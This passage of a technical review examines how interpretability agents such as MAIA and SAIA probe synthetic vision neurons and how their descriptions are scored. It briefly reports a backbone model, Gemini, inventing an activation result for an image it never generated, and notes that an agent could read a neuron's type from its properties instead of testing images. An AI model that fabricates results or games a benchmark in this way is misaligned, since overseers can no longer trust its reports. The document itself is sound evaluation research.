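A picture of a ball in a hand makes the mask hard to interpret, because the mask may include some of the fingers. Since the gate ignores position, the agent could use a picture with the ball at one end of a table and the hand at the other. It could also ignore the mask and test a few more images with either the ball or the hand blurred. Blurring the ball should lower the activation gradually, while blurring the hand should make no difference until the detector can no longer find it, at which point the activation should drop to zero.

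None of the 19 context-gated units is an exact reversal of another, so no pair in the set directly tests whether agents get the roles right. MAIA's instructions give "the blue sky background behind a bridge" as an example of a good label, which describes sky in the context of a bridge. One of the units is close to the reverse, responding to a bridge if there is sky. An agent that borrowed the example for this unit would name the right two concepts but reverse their roles.

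Four images are also too few when a broader word covers both concepts. For the either-or unit "dog or horse", the description "animals" predicts the same responses as the correct one to all four images: a lawn, a dog, a horse, and a dog with a horse. The agent needs a fifth image, of a cat or a cow, to find out that "animals" is too general. The same problem arises with "truck or train", where "vehicles" would also fit the four images, and with "red or purple". Pairs such as "firework or whisker" don't have this problem, since hardly any other description covers both. Mu and Andreas faced the same question with real neurons when they sorted long "or" formulas into those whose concepts share an underlying idea and those whose concepts don't.

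### When the context is almost always there

To discover a gate, an agent needs a picture of the concept without its context. For some of the listed units, such pictures are ordinary, such as a suit without a tie, snow without a road or a cup without a handle. But "bridge, if there is sky" requires a bridge with no sky, which is a problem (as it is for "building, if there is sky") because most pictures of bridges are taken outdoors from some distance.

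Suppose that 19 out of 20 generated pictures of bridges contain some sky. If an agent tests ten of them, there is about a 60 percent chance ($0.95^{10}$) that all ten contain sky, and then every result will fit the label "bridge". If the neuron fails to respond to a picture without sky, the agent could easily attribute the failure to a badly drawn bridge. Pictures of dogs are probably more evenly split between those with and without leashes, so testing ten random ones would at least produce results that need explaining.

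This difficulty also arises with real neurons, which have no known label to settle it. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco ask whether a neuron that responds to pictures of planes recognises planes, or only planes in the sky. For one of Mu and Andreas's neurons, the best single concept was "river" and the best three-concept formula was "river or bridge or rope bridge". They summarised the neuron as "bridges, possibly over water". The "or" in the formula doesn't settle whether the water matters, because bridges and rivers appear in the same photographs. In the open-vocabulary experiments, some of the disagreement between human and model annotations had a similar source. For eight percent of the concepts, the difference involved two things, such as a traffic light and a road, that appeared together in more than three quarters of the images concerned.

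MAIA can try to make the missing picture by generating a bridge and then editing the image with a written instruction. According to the documentation it receives, it should request replacements instead of removals, which the editing model handles badly. So "remove the sky" might become "replace the sky with a cliff". Rott Shaham and colleagues report that the editor they used, InstructPix2Pix, still tends to fail on unusual changes and on changes that refer to the position of other objects. Replacing everything behind a bridge is arguably both.

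A failed edit can mislead the agent in either direction. If a strip of sky survives between the cables and the detector finds it, the gate stays open, the activation barely changes, and the agent would wrongly conclude that the sky doesn't matter. If the edit damages the bridge so badly that the detector no longer recognises it, the activation drops to zero and the agent would conclude that the sky does matter. That is correct for this unit, but the same edit would give the same result on a plain bridge neuron, where the conclusion is wrong. The agent can guard against both errors by inspecting the edited picture before interpreting the activation.

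It may be better to use an unedited picture that leaves the sky out, such as a footbridge seen from directly above or a walkway inside a shopping centre. But a bridge seen from above looks quite different, so the detector may give it a lower score. The fairest comparison would be two pictures taken from nearly the same angle, with one tilted up just far enough to include the horizon.

The MAIA set already contains a useful control for this, because six of the 19 gated concepts (bird, bridge, building, dog, grass and sky) also appear in the list of single-concept neurons. If nearly every clear picture of a bridge has sky in it, the 15 exemplars for "bridge" and for "bridge, if there is sky" will be almost the same. An agent that labels both units "bridge" has missed the gate, and one that labels both "bridge against the sky" has guessed it from the exemplars.

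## How an agent investigates a synthetic neuron

MAIA chooses its own experiments rather than working from a given list of images, so whether it finds a gate or a second concept depends on those choices and on how well its tools run the experiments.

### One round of the loop

In 2024 MAIA's backbone, the general-purpose model that does its reasoning, was GPT-4V. At the start of a run GPT-4V receives the documentation for a small library of Python functions, followed by a task, which is to describe the visual concepts that activate one neuron most. It then works in rounds:

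1. MAIA lists several hypotheses about what activates the neuron.
2. It writes a Python function that obtains images, runs them through the neuron and logs the outcome.
3. A Python interpreter runs the function and returns the activation for each image, with a copy of the image that is dark everywhere except where the neuron responded.
4. MAIA compares the results with its hypotheses, revises the list and plans another experiment.

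Once MAIA is confident in a hypothesis, it writes a description of the neuron and a short label. Rott Shaham and colleagues gave eight human researchers the same task and functions. The researchers took a median of 7 interactions per neuron and as many as 39 on difficult ones.

MAIA investigates synthetic neurons through the same interface as neurons in trained networks. In the software that Rott Shaham and colleagues released, one program runs both kinds, and the user switches to the synthetic set by changing the model name. An agent could still tell them apart by their activations, because a synthetic activation is a detector's confidence and never exceeds 1, while neurons in trained networks often have larger activations.

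The setup may also reveal to the agent how a synthetic neuron combines concepts. To pick a synthetic neuron, the user enters its type ("mono", "or" or "and") where the layer name would go for a real neuron. MAIA's documentation lists the layer name as a neuron property that the agent's code can read. If the program stores the type there, an agent could read it without testing a single image. Nothing suggests that GPT-4V did this, but anyone who repeats the test with a stronger model should hide the type first.

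### What each tool can reveal

MAIA often begins with a single function call that returns the exemplars with their activations and masks. For a single-concept neuron such as "frog", the exemplars are nearly enough to identify the concept.

To go beyond the exemplars, MAIA writes text prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and measures how the neuron responds to the pictures. It can also edit pictures with InstructPix2Pix, which lets it test things that hardly any photographs show, such as a horse with antelope horns. Editing is also the most direct way to look for a gate. On the project page, Rott Shaham and colleagues describe using it to check whether the neuron's response requires a certain feature.

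According to the documentation, the editing function generates a picture from a text prompt and then edits that picture, so MAIA cannot edit an exemplar. If a photograph of a dog on a leash strongly activates the neuron, MAIA can't replace the leash in that photograph. It has to generate another picture of a dog on a leash, confirm that this one also activates the neuron, and then edit it.

Two further functions pass images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. One describes each image separately and the other summarises what a group of images has in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added them to limit confirmation bias, since a model working from the hypothesis "dogs" may report dogs where there are none. They observed that MAIA used these functions when its earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated.

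The fresh instance concentrates on the highlighted region, though, so it could miss a gating condition. For example, the neuron "ball, if there is a hand" highlights only the ball. The hands are mostly in the darkened part of each picture, so the instance might well summarize the exemplars as "balls". Either-or neurons don't have this problem because they highlight both concepts.

The last tool is the log. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explain that logging an experiment adds its results to MAIA's later prompts. MAIA chooses what to log, and anything it leaves out is unavailable in later rounds. If it logs five bridges that activated the neuron but omits the one that scored zero, it loses its only evidence of the gate.

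### A run that tried two of the four combinations

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated a neuron in a trained network. The exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as explanations, and tested each separately with generated and edited images. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the neuron's activation rose.

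That experiment tests a face alone and a face with a bow tie, which are two of the four possible combinations. It shows that the bow tie makes a difference, but not that a bow tie is enough by itself. To test that, MAIA would need a picture of a bow tie that nobody is wearing. Rott Shaham and colleagues also show MAIA generating a bow tie on a child and one on a pet, but both pictures still include a wearer.

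The same two images would lead to a wrong answer for the synthetic neuron "suit, if there is a tie". This unit returns zero for a man in a suit with an open collar. If a tie is added, it returns the detector's confidence in the suit, say 0.8. An agent that reasoned as MAIA did about the bow tie would conclude that the neuron responds to ties. Testing a picture of a tie on a hanger would reveal the mistake, because the unit returns zero for that too. The mask is also a clue because it covers the suit, but it may easily include the tie as well.

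The released program saves each run as a web page, so someone could run MAIA on the 43 neurons that combine two concepts and count how often it tries all four combinations. This would help explain its errors, because an agent that never tested a tie without a suit needs a different fix from one that ran the test and misread the result.

### What the instructions include and omit

The instructions prepare MAIA fairly well for either-or neurons. Rott Shaham and colleagues tell it that a neuron may respond to a group of unrelated concepts, and give "dogs OR cars OR birds" as an example hypothesis. If MAIA finds several concepts, they ask it to join them with "OR" in its description and label each one separately.

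MAIA's instructions don't describe gated neurons, which respond to a concept only when something else is present, or suggest testing an object without its usual surroundings. Some of the sample labels include a context, such as "wheels on cars" and "grass surrounding animals". But "wheels on cars" could describe a neuron that ignores bicycle wheels, or one that responds to any wheel as long as there is a car in the picture.

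Two of the gated units, "wheel, if there is a racecar" and "grass, if there is a dog", are very close to these sample labels. If MAIA labels the first "wheels on cars", it may have discovered the gate, or it may have seen some wheels and copied the phrase from the samples. Only the record of its experiments could show which happened.

The instructions also favour specific descriptions, with "dogs running on the grass" as a better answer than "dog". This could cause the opposite error on a single-concept neuron. If most of the exemplars for "dog" show lawns, MAIA might include the grass even though the neuron doesn't respond to it.

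Another experiment by Rott Shaham and colleagues suggests that it matters whether MAIA's instructions describe gates. They trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds in which each breed tended to appear against a particular type of background. They then had MAIA sort 50 of the classifier's neurons into those that respond to one breed in any setting and those that don't. This time the instructions said explicitly that a neuron might respond to a breed only in certain contexts. MAIA often tested all four breeds in different environments, and when a neuron's exemplars all had the same background, it tested whether the background was responsible.

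MAIA kept 22 neurons. A new classifier that used only those was 83.7 percent accurate on pictures that paired the breeds with different backgrounds, compared with 75.7 percent for one that used 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. So MAIA could investigate context when instructed to. The task was easier in one respect than investigating a synthetic neuron, because the instructions listed the five possible environments, while MAIA has to guess a synthetic neuron's context.

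The rule that MAIA should update its hypotheses only on higher activations could make both kinds of combined neuron harder to identify, even when MAIA tests each concept alone. Suppose the exemplars for "dog or car" are all dogs with activations above 0.9, and MAIA generates a car and gets 0.7. The neuron has responded strongly to something that isn't a dog, but 0.7 is lower than the exemplars' activations, so under a literal reading of the rule MAIA should leave its hypothesis at "dogs". With a gated neuron, the informative result is a drop to zero, which the rule also excludes.

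The log may add to the effect, because once MAIA has looked at the exemplars, the log can include an instruction to keep experimenting while activations stay below a threshold. This may prevent MAIA from stopping too early, but it encourages MAIA to look for images that activate the neuron more strongly, when an image that activates it less might be more informative.

This argument is an inference from the wording, and Rott Shaham and colleagues didn't test the rule's effect. Some evidence suggests the effect isn't large. The instructions for the dog breeds contained the same rule, and MAIA still checked the backgrounds. MAIA is also instructed to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis, which it couldn't do if it ignored every low activation. Deleting the rule and repeating the runs would show how much it matters.

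A later agent has tools for examining weaker responses. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* describes an agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, that explains features (patterns of internal activity) of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Its tools sample examples from the whole range of activations and find contrasting cases that don't activate the feature. It can also score a draft explanation during the investigation and revise it. For a vision neuron, a contrasting case would be an image of a bridge that gets no response. An agent that received a few of these at the start would have a reason to look for what they lack.

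### Where runs went wrong

In one run, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated the neuron more than any exemplar had. It stopped there and described the neuron in terms specific to that image, without checking whether a more general description would fit. Rott Shaham and colleagues classify this as confirmation bias. MIT CSAIL separately mentions premature conclusions from minimal evidence, which seems to fit equally well. The rule about higher activations may have contributed, since under that rule a record activation is a reason to change the hypothesis.

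An agent could make the same mistake with a synthetic neuron, since a generated image of a frog under water might score higher than every exemplar only because the frog's outline is clearer.

The image tools caused other errors. Stable Diffusion had difficulty assigning attributes to the right parts of a picture, so a request for a red car beside a blue door might produce a blue car. InstructPix2Pix couldn't replace a person with a vase. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that these failures sometimes led MAIA to a wrong answer.

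Failed edits cause the most trouble when the agent tests for a gate, because leftover context, such as the strip of sky behind the bridge, can keep the activation high. Both image models date from 2022, and current ones would probably make fewer of these errors.

Some failures came from the backbone model. Rott Shaham and colleagues tried LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro in place of GPT-4V. Both tended to describe the images instead of revising their hypotheses, and sometimes made up results. After testing a picture of a dog on grass, Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat on grass, a picture it had never generated.

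The two models also copied example code from the documentation, including its prompt "a dog standing on the grass". One example then replaces the dog with a lion. This happens to be the right experiment for the unit "grass, if there is a dog", because it removes the dog but keeps the grass, and the activation should fall to zero. An agent could therefore find the dog condition by copying the example, so success on this unit is little evidence that it can design such a test itself.

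### Which tools made a difference

To find out how much the tools contribute, Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA with some of them removed or replaced. One version had only the exemplars, and another had only generated images. They also replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a newer generator from OpenAI. They scored each version with a predictive test, which uses MAIA's description to choose images that should activate the neuron and neutral images that should not. The table gives the average activation for each group.

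| Trained network | Exemplars only: should activate / neutral | Stable Diffusion 1.5: should activate / neutral | DALL-E 3: should activate / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

A good description produces a large gap between the two numbers. On CLIP, the gap was 0.44 with exemplars alone, 1.87 with Stable Diffusion and 2.44 with DALL-E 3. On ResNet-152, Stable Diffusion raised the gap only slightly, from 1.99 with exemplars alone to 2.23, while DALL-E 3 raised it to 3.11. On DINO, a vision network unrelated to the detector inside the synthetic neurons, DALL-E 3 did slightly worse than Stable Diffusion.

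Rott Shaham and colleagues report that neither reduced version matched the full system on average, and that MAIA did best when it started from exemplars and then tested generated images. The column headings in their table give only the source of the images, so it isn't clear whether the Stable Diffusion figures belong to the full system or to the version without exemplars. The table also covers only about 25 neurons per network and gives no margins of error.

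*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* suggests, based on the improvement with DALL-E 3, that the quality of MAIA's tools may limit it more than its ability to use them. The results for ResNet-152 and CLIP fit this view. But DALL-E 3 also made the images for the predictive test, so part of the gain could come from the agent having already seen how the neuron responds to DALL-E 3's style. Scoring the same descriptions on photographs would remove this advantage.

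All these figures are for neurons in trained networks, and there are none for the synthetic neurons, where the tools could matter quite differently. Exemplars alone may be enough to identify a "frog" neuron, but not a gated unit, whose exemplars all contain both concepts. None of the versions removed only the editing function, so its own contribution is unknown. Testing the agent on the 19 gated units with and without that function would measure its contribution on the neurons where it should help most.

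## How answers are scored and what the first test found

An agent's description of a synthetic neuron rarely repeats the ground-truth label word for word, so someone has to judge how good it is. In one of the MAIA paper's examples, the label is "tail" and the description is "fluffy and textured animal tails". Rott Shaham and colleagues had people choose which of two descriptions was closer to the label, and also tested how well each description predicted the neuron's response to new images.

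### The forced-choice test

In the forced-choice test, a judge saw the ground-truth label and two descriptions of the same neuron, and picked the description closer to the label. For "tail", the choice was between the description about fluffy tails and "circular objects and animals". Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each pair, and each was paid 10 cents per judgement.

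The descriptions came from MAIA, MILAN and the eight interpretability researchers who had used MAIA's functions. These experts described only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, about 21, with one expert per neuron. Judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73 percent of trials, the experts' to MILAN's in 83 percent, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53 percent.

Rott Shaham and colleagues print 95 percent confidence intervals of between ±0.0004 and ±0.001 for these shares, which is far too narrow. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent judgements favours one method, the interval is roughly

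$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Ten judges for each of 85 neurons make 850 judgements, which gives an interval of ±0.03 for the comparison of MAIA with MILAN. An interval of ±0.0004 would take about 4.7 million judgements and cost $470,000 at the study's pay rate. The printed figures are roughly the size of the squared standard errors, so the calculation may have omitted a square root.

Even ±0.03 understates the uncertainty, because ten judgements of the same neuron aren't independent. If one description of a frog neuron is "frogs" and the other is "white areas", all ten judges will probably agree, so the judgements after the first add almost no information. If the ten always agreed, each neuron would count as a single judgement. The true uncertainty lies between the values in the last two columns of this table.

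| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Judgements | Interval if all are independent | Interval if judges always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 0.73 | about 850 | ±0.03 | ±0.09 |
| Experts or MILAN | 0.83 | about 210 | ±0.05 | ±0.16 |
| MAIA or experts | 0.53 | about 210 | ±0.07 | ±0.21 |

MAIA's and the experts' leads over MILAN hold in either column. But the MAIA paper's statement that judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to the experts' has little support. MAIA's share was 0.53, and even the narrower interval runs from 0.46 to 0.60, which includes an even split.

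Judges preferred MAIA to the experts 53 percent of the time, even though the experts did better against MILAN (0.83) than MAIA did (0.73). A common model of pairwise preferences gives each method a strength and takes the odds of winning to be the ratio of the two strengths. The experts' odds against MILAN are 0.83/0.17, or 4.9, and MAIA's are 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. The experts' odds against MAIA should then be about 1.8, so the model predicts that judges would prefer MAIA only 36 percent of the time. The comparisons cover different sets of neurons, though, and with only 21 neurons in the smaller set, chance could account for the mismatch.

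Careless judging is a smaller worry. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had Mechanical Turk workers mark which images contained a clear concept such as a lizard, and found that about 13 percent of the answers were wrong. Suppose the MAIA judges picked the wrong description equally often. The share for MAIA over MILAN would then have been 0.81 without the errors, since

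$$\frac{0.73-0.13}{1-2\times 0.13}\approx 0.81,$$

while the share for MAIA over the experts would have gone from 0.53 to 0.54. Random errors pull every result towards one half, so they could hide a lead but wouldn't create one.

### What a preference cannot show

If MAIA described the unit "dog, if there is a leash" as "dogs" and MILAN described it as "circular objects", every judge should choose "dogs", and MAIA would win all ten trials with a description that omits the leash. In the "tail" example, the better description is too narrow. It specifies fluffy tails, which would wrongly rule out a fish, but the label doesn't restrict the neuron to fluffy tails. Neither mistake lowers the score unless the competing description avoids it.

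The comparison with the experts has the same weakness. The experts worked from MAIA's instructions, which don't describe gated neurons. If an expert and MAIA both write "dogs", the judges still have to pick one, so the share moves towards one half. One would expect a result of 0.53 whether both had found most of the gates or both had missed them.

Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report results by neuron type, so the test doesn't show which kinds of selectivity MAIA recovered. About half the neurons are selective for a single concept. If judges preferred MAIA in 90 percent of trials for those neurons and 55 percent for the rest, the overall share would be about 73 percent, the same as if they preferred it in 73 percent of trials for every type. To tell these cases apart, judges would need to answer separate questions about each description, such as whether it mentions the dog, whether it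 mentions the leash, and whether it makes the leash a requirement.

A program that measures how similar each description is to the label would be cheaper than judges, but its scores could be badly misleading. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), which introduced the DnD labelling method, used the human annotations in MILANNOTATIONS as the correct answers for real neurons. Giving every neuron the same description, "depictions", produced a higher similarity score than any actual method. The paper suggests that the annotators disagreed so much that a vague word matched their answers better, on average, than a specific one. Labels for synthetic neurons are less noisy because the builders picked one for each neuron, but anyone who automates the comparison should still first check what score "depictions" gets.

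### The predictive test

The predictive test, which Rott Shaham and colleagues also used to compare versions of MAIA with different tools, doesn't involve the label at all. It has three steps:

1. A fresh instance of GPT-4 receives the descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the expert. For each one it writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral images, which makes 42 prompts per neuron.
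2. Another instance of GPT-4 goes through the 42 prompts and picks, for each description, the seven that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
3. An image generator produces the pictures, and the neuron's activations on the two groups are averaged for each description.

For the description "intricate masks", the prompts might include a Venetian mask and a tribal mask, with a red bus and a field of flowers as neutral images. The prompts go into a common pool, so GPT-4 can also test a description on images that another description suggested. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that the test mainly ranks the methods against each other and is informative only if at least some descriptions lead to relevant prompts.

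On the synthetic neurons, MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'. Rott Shaham and colleagues report this result as an average over the whole set, so it doesn't separate the types either. They give detailed figures for neurons in trained networks. This table shows the gap between the two averages for those neurons (larger is better). The experts again described only a quarter of them.

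| Trained network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.30 |
| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

The paper's overall DINO averages for MAIA and the experts don't match its figures for the individual layers, so the gaps in the DINO row are calculated from the layer figures, weighted by the number of neurons in each layer. The printed averages would give gaps of 1.39 for MAIA and 2.20 for the experts, and MAIA would then hardly beat MILAN on this network.

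Most of the gap comes from the later layers. In one early block of ResNet-152, MAIA's gap was 0.09 and the experts' was −0.18, so the images the experts expected to activate the neurons activated them less than the neutral images did. Because these are real neurons, we can't know whether the experts described them badly or whether no short phrase would have worked. For a synthetic neuron, a short phrase that works always exists, apart from the detector's errors.

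The predictive test does penalise a description that omits the gating condition. Suppose the "dog, if there is a leash" unit returns 0.8 when both are present. The description "dogs on leashes" should score close to 0.8 on its seven images. If two of the seven images for "dogs" happen to include a leash, that description would average about 0.23.

It works much less well for either-or neurons. Suppose the neuron for "dog or car" returns 0.8 for a dog and 0.4 for a car. The correct description might lead to four pictures of dogs and three of cars, which average 0.63. The half-right description "dogs" leads to seven pictures of dogs, which average 0.8. The difference would shrink if some of the neutral images for "dogs" showed cars, but three of the seven would have to show cars for the two descriptions to score the same.

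### Scoring one description at a time

*CoSy* turned this kind of test into a benchmark that scores each description separately, without competitors. An image generator makes pictures from the description, and a large set of ordinary photographs serves as the control. If $A_1$ holds the neuron's activations on the generated pictures and $A_0$ its activations on the control photographs, the two scores are

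$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b], \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_0}.$$

AUC is the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control photograph does, so a meaningless description should score about 0.5 and a perfect description should score 1. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the difference between the neuron's average activation on the generated pictures, $\bar b$, and on the controls, $\bar a$, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations, $s_0$.

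A check of these scores used another kind of neuron with a known answer, the output neurons of image classifiers. Each output neuron stands for one class, such as "coffee mug", so the class name should be a good description. On 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers, the true names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had between 0.44 and 0.49. That is reassuring, but an agent that investigates a neuron is much more likely to give a nearly right description than a random one, and nearly right descriptions are harder to catch.

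On neurons inside six trained networks, MILAN's average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of its descriptions were as vague as "white areas" or "nothing", although *CoSy* notes that image generators struggle to draw such things. MAIA's 73 to 27 lead over MILAN was therefore a lead over a weak baseline. MILAN did have one advantage on the synthetic neurons, because their labels come from the same annotations it was trained on.

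### Missing and extra concepts

A score is useful for combined neurons only if it drops when part of the answer is missing or wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Both start with a correct description and a list of the images it fits in a large collection. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the list, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds random other images until the list is twice as long, which imitates a description that is too general. A score passes if these changes make it fall noticeably for more than 90 percent of neurons, both real ones and idealised ones that match their concept perfectly.

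The mistakes agents make with combined neurons are naming only one concept of an either-or neuron and leaving out a required context. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the first makes the description too specific and the second makes it too general.

The table below shows how several scores treat the description "dogs" in each case. The example uses 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show a dog and another 100 show a car. Half the dogs are on leashes. To keep the arithmetic simple, each unit returns 1 when its rule holds and 0 otherwise, and MAD is left as a plain difference. The correct description would score 1 in every row.

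| Score | "Dogs" for "dog or car" | "Dogs" for "dog, if there is a leash" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of activating images that the description fits | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision: share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between activation and description | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Overlap: images in both groups divided by images in either | 0.50 | 0.50 |

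AUC and MAD barely change when half of the either-or answer is missing, because cars are rare. The 100 dog pictures all activate the neuron, so their average is 1. The other 9,900 pictures include the 100 cars, which raise that group's average only to 0.01, so the difference is still 0.99. On the *CoSy* benchmark, the half-right answer wouldn't lose even that 0.01, because the control photographs are the same for every description.

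Correlation and overlap fall substantially for both mistakes. Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues checked, these two were among only five that passed both checks. In their experiments on real neurons, deleting half the labels lowered the correlation for 99 percent of neurons, but it lowered MAD for only 60 percent and the version of AUC that *CoSy* uses for only 53 percent. Oikarinen and colleagues class MAIA's predictive test as a close relative of MAD, so it should share MAD's weakness.

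They also tested the scores on neurons whose correct descriptions are known, such as output neurons, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, overlap 0.81, *CoSy*'s version of AUC 0.76 and MAD 0.70.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace the problem to the use of generated images. A picture made from the prompt "dog" is known to show a dog, but nobody has checked which of the control photographs also contain dogs, and scores such as correlation need that information for every image. The researchers suggest using generated images only to measure precision, using existing photographs to measure recall, and then combining the two.

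Oikarinen and colleagues estimate in their crowdsourcing study that paying three people to check a whole dataset of photographs against one description of one neuron would cost about $600. They reduced this to 72 cents with two changes. They showed raters mainly the images most likely to affect the correlation, and weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection. They also combined each person's answers with a model's estimate of whether the concept was present.

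Scoring could take even less compute for synthetic neurons. A builder could make a second unit by giving the agent's answer to the same detector, run both units on the same photographs, and measure how much their responses overlap. If the agent answered "dogs" for a "dog or car" unit, the second unit would miss all the cars. Some of the detector's mistakes wouldn't affect the comparison, because a garden hose that activates the original "snake" unit would also activate a second "snake" unit. The method would work best for short answers, since the detector handles long phrases poorly.

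### How rankings change with the score

The choice of score affects which method ranks first. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that works somewhat like an agent with a single tool. A small language model reads a list of concepts and their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the new concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general concept, the highest-scoring concept becomes the neuron's description.

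On six trained networks, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 and an average MAD of 3.71. The next best method, CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image-text model to pick the best match from a fixed list of words, had 0.84 and 2.74. But LINE chooses descriptions by almost the same measure *CoSy* uses to grade them, and both used the same image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither *CoSy* score passes all the sanity checks, so they also computed the correlation between each neuron's activations and a model's rating of how well the description fits each photograph.

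LINE still came first overall, but its correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for DnD. On the two networks trained to recognise scenes, DnD had the higher correlation, even though LINE had clearly beaten it on AUC. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different image generator, its correlation hardly changed. Its *CoSy* scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

They also report that when a neuron responds to several concepts, LINE may explore only one of them. This is to be expected, because LINE looks for the highest average activation. On the "dog or car" unit, for example, adding cars to the description "dogs" would lower the score.

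MAIA did less well when Oikarinen and colleagues scored it by correlation. They reran it with GPT-4o, a newer model than the original GPT-4V, on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, and had two people judge 90 images for each description. MAIA's average correlation was 0.12, about the same as DnD's, while CLIP-Dissect reached 0.16 and Linear Explanations reached 0.19. In an automated comparison, MAIA beat MILAN by 0.14 to 0.09 on one classifier and 0.15 to 0.02 on the other, so its lead over MILAN doesn't seem to depend on which score is used.

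Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why methods that use language models didn't do better. The quality of these methods' descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron, and MAIA produced no description on the first attempt for about 10 neurons in one classifier and 20 in the other. The methods also focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific. MAIA's instructions ask for specific descriptions, and its predictive test does little to penalise them. Linear Explanations can choose only from a predefined set of concepts, but it chooses concepts that fit both the weak and strong activations of a neuron.

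## Detectors with a planted dependence on an attribute or a context

Only 19 of the synthetic neurons that Rott Shaham and colleagues built for MAIA had a gate, and they reported no separate result for those 19. Some of the same researchers have since built a larger set in which every unit depends on a condition. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (NeurIPS 2025) describes 130 object detectors, such as a bus detector that responds fully only to red buses. In these planted-reliance models, the researchers deliberately lower the detector's score when a chosen attribute or context is missing.

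The researchers built the detectors to test a new agent, SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent). Like MAIA, it forms hypotheses and runs experiments, but it also then tests its own conclusion and starts again if the test fails.

SAIA's task is narrower than MAIA's. SAIA's instructions name the object, so with a bus detector, for example, it only has to find out which buses the detector responds to most strongly. The instructions also tell SAIA to look for biases and suggest some kinds, including settings, people's age and gender, and lighting or camera angle. MAIA's instructions gave no such hint about gates. SAIA's scores on the new models therefore can't be compared with MAIA's scores on the older neurons.

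The instructions include two sample answers, a dog detector that prefers white dogs and a surfboard detector that prefers surfboards on a beach. Five of the models depend on the colour white and five on a beach, so the samples may help a little. They could also mislead, because the two surfboard detectors in the benchmark depend on whether a man or a woman is in the picture.

### One model for the object, another for the attribute

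For a bird detector that relies on beaches, one call runs as follows:

1. Grounding DINO, the detector inside MAIA's synthetic neurons, looks for a bird. If it finds none, the planted-reliance model returns a random number between 0 and 0.1.
2. If Grounding DINO finds a bird, a second model checks whether the picture shows a beach.
3. If there is a beach, the planted-reliance model returns Grounding DINO's score unchanged. If there isn't, it returns a lower score.

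The second model is usually SigLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. For a colour, the text names the attribute and the object together, as in "a red bus". MAIA's gated neurons detect their two concepts separately, so they couldn't express this kind of dependence. A red car beside a blue bus shouldn't match "a red bus", although that depends on how well SigLIP connects the colour to the right object.

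The second model for age and gender is FairFace, a classifier that estimates both from a person's face. An apron detector that depends on the wearer being a woman may therefore return a low score for a woman with her back to the camera.

The models fall into four groups. The numbers in this table come from the lists in the appendix.

| Group | Examples | Models listed |
|---|---|---|
| Object attributes (colour, material) | A bus, if it is red; a vase, if it is ceramic | 31 |
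| Context attributes (setting, state) | A car, if it is in a city; a keyboard, if someone is typing on it | 40 |
| Demographic attributes | An apron, if a woman wears it; glasses, if an older person wears them | 30 |
| Counterfactual demographic attributes | An apron, if a man wears it; glasses, if a younger person wears them | 30 |

The lists add up to 131, one more than the stated total. The 18 kinds of reliance are five colours, two materials, six settings, two genders, two age groups and a mixed category of states, such as an open umbrella or a flying kite.

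The counterfactual group has detectors for the same objects as the demographic group, but with the demographic dependence reversed. For example, the demographic group has a tie detector that relies on men, and the counterfactual group has one that relies on women. Comparing the two groups should therefore show whether an agent finds a dependence more easily when it fits a stereotype.

### How much the score falls

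A number called the discount factor, $\alpha$, sets how strongly the model depends on the attribute. If $s$ is Grounding DINO's score for the object, the planted-reliance model returns

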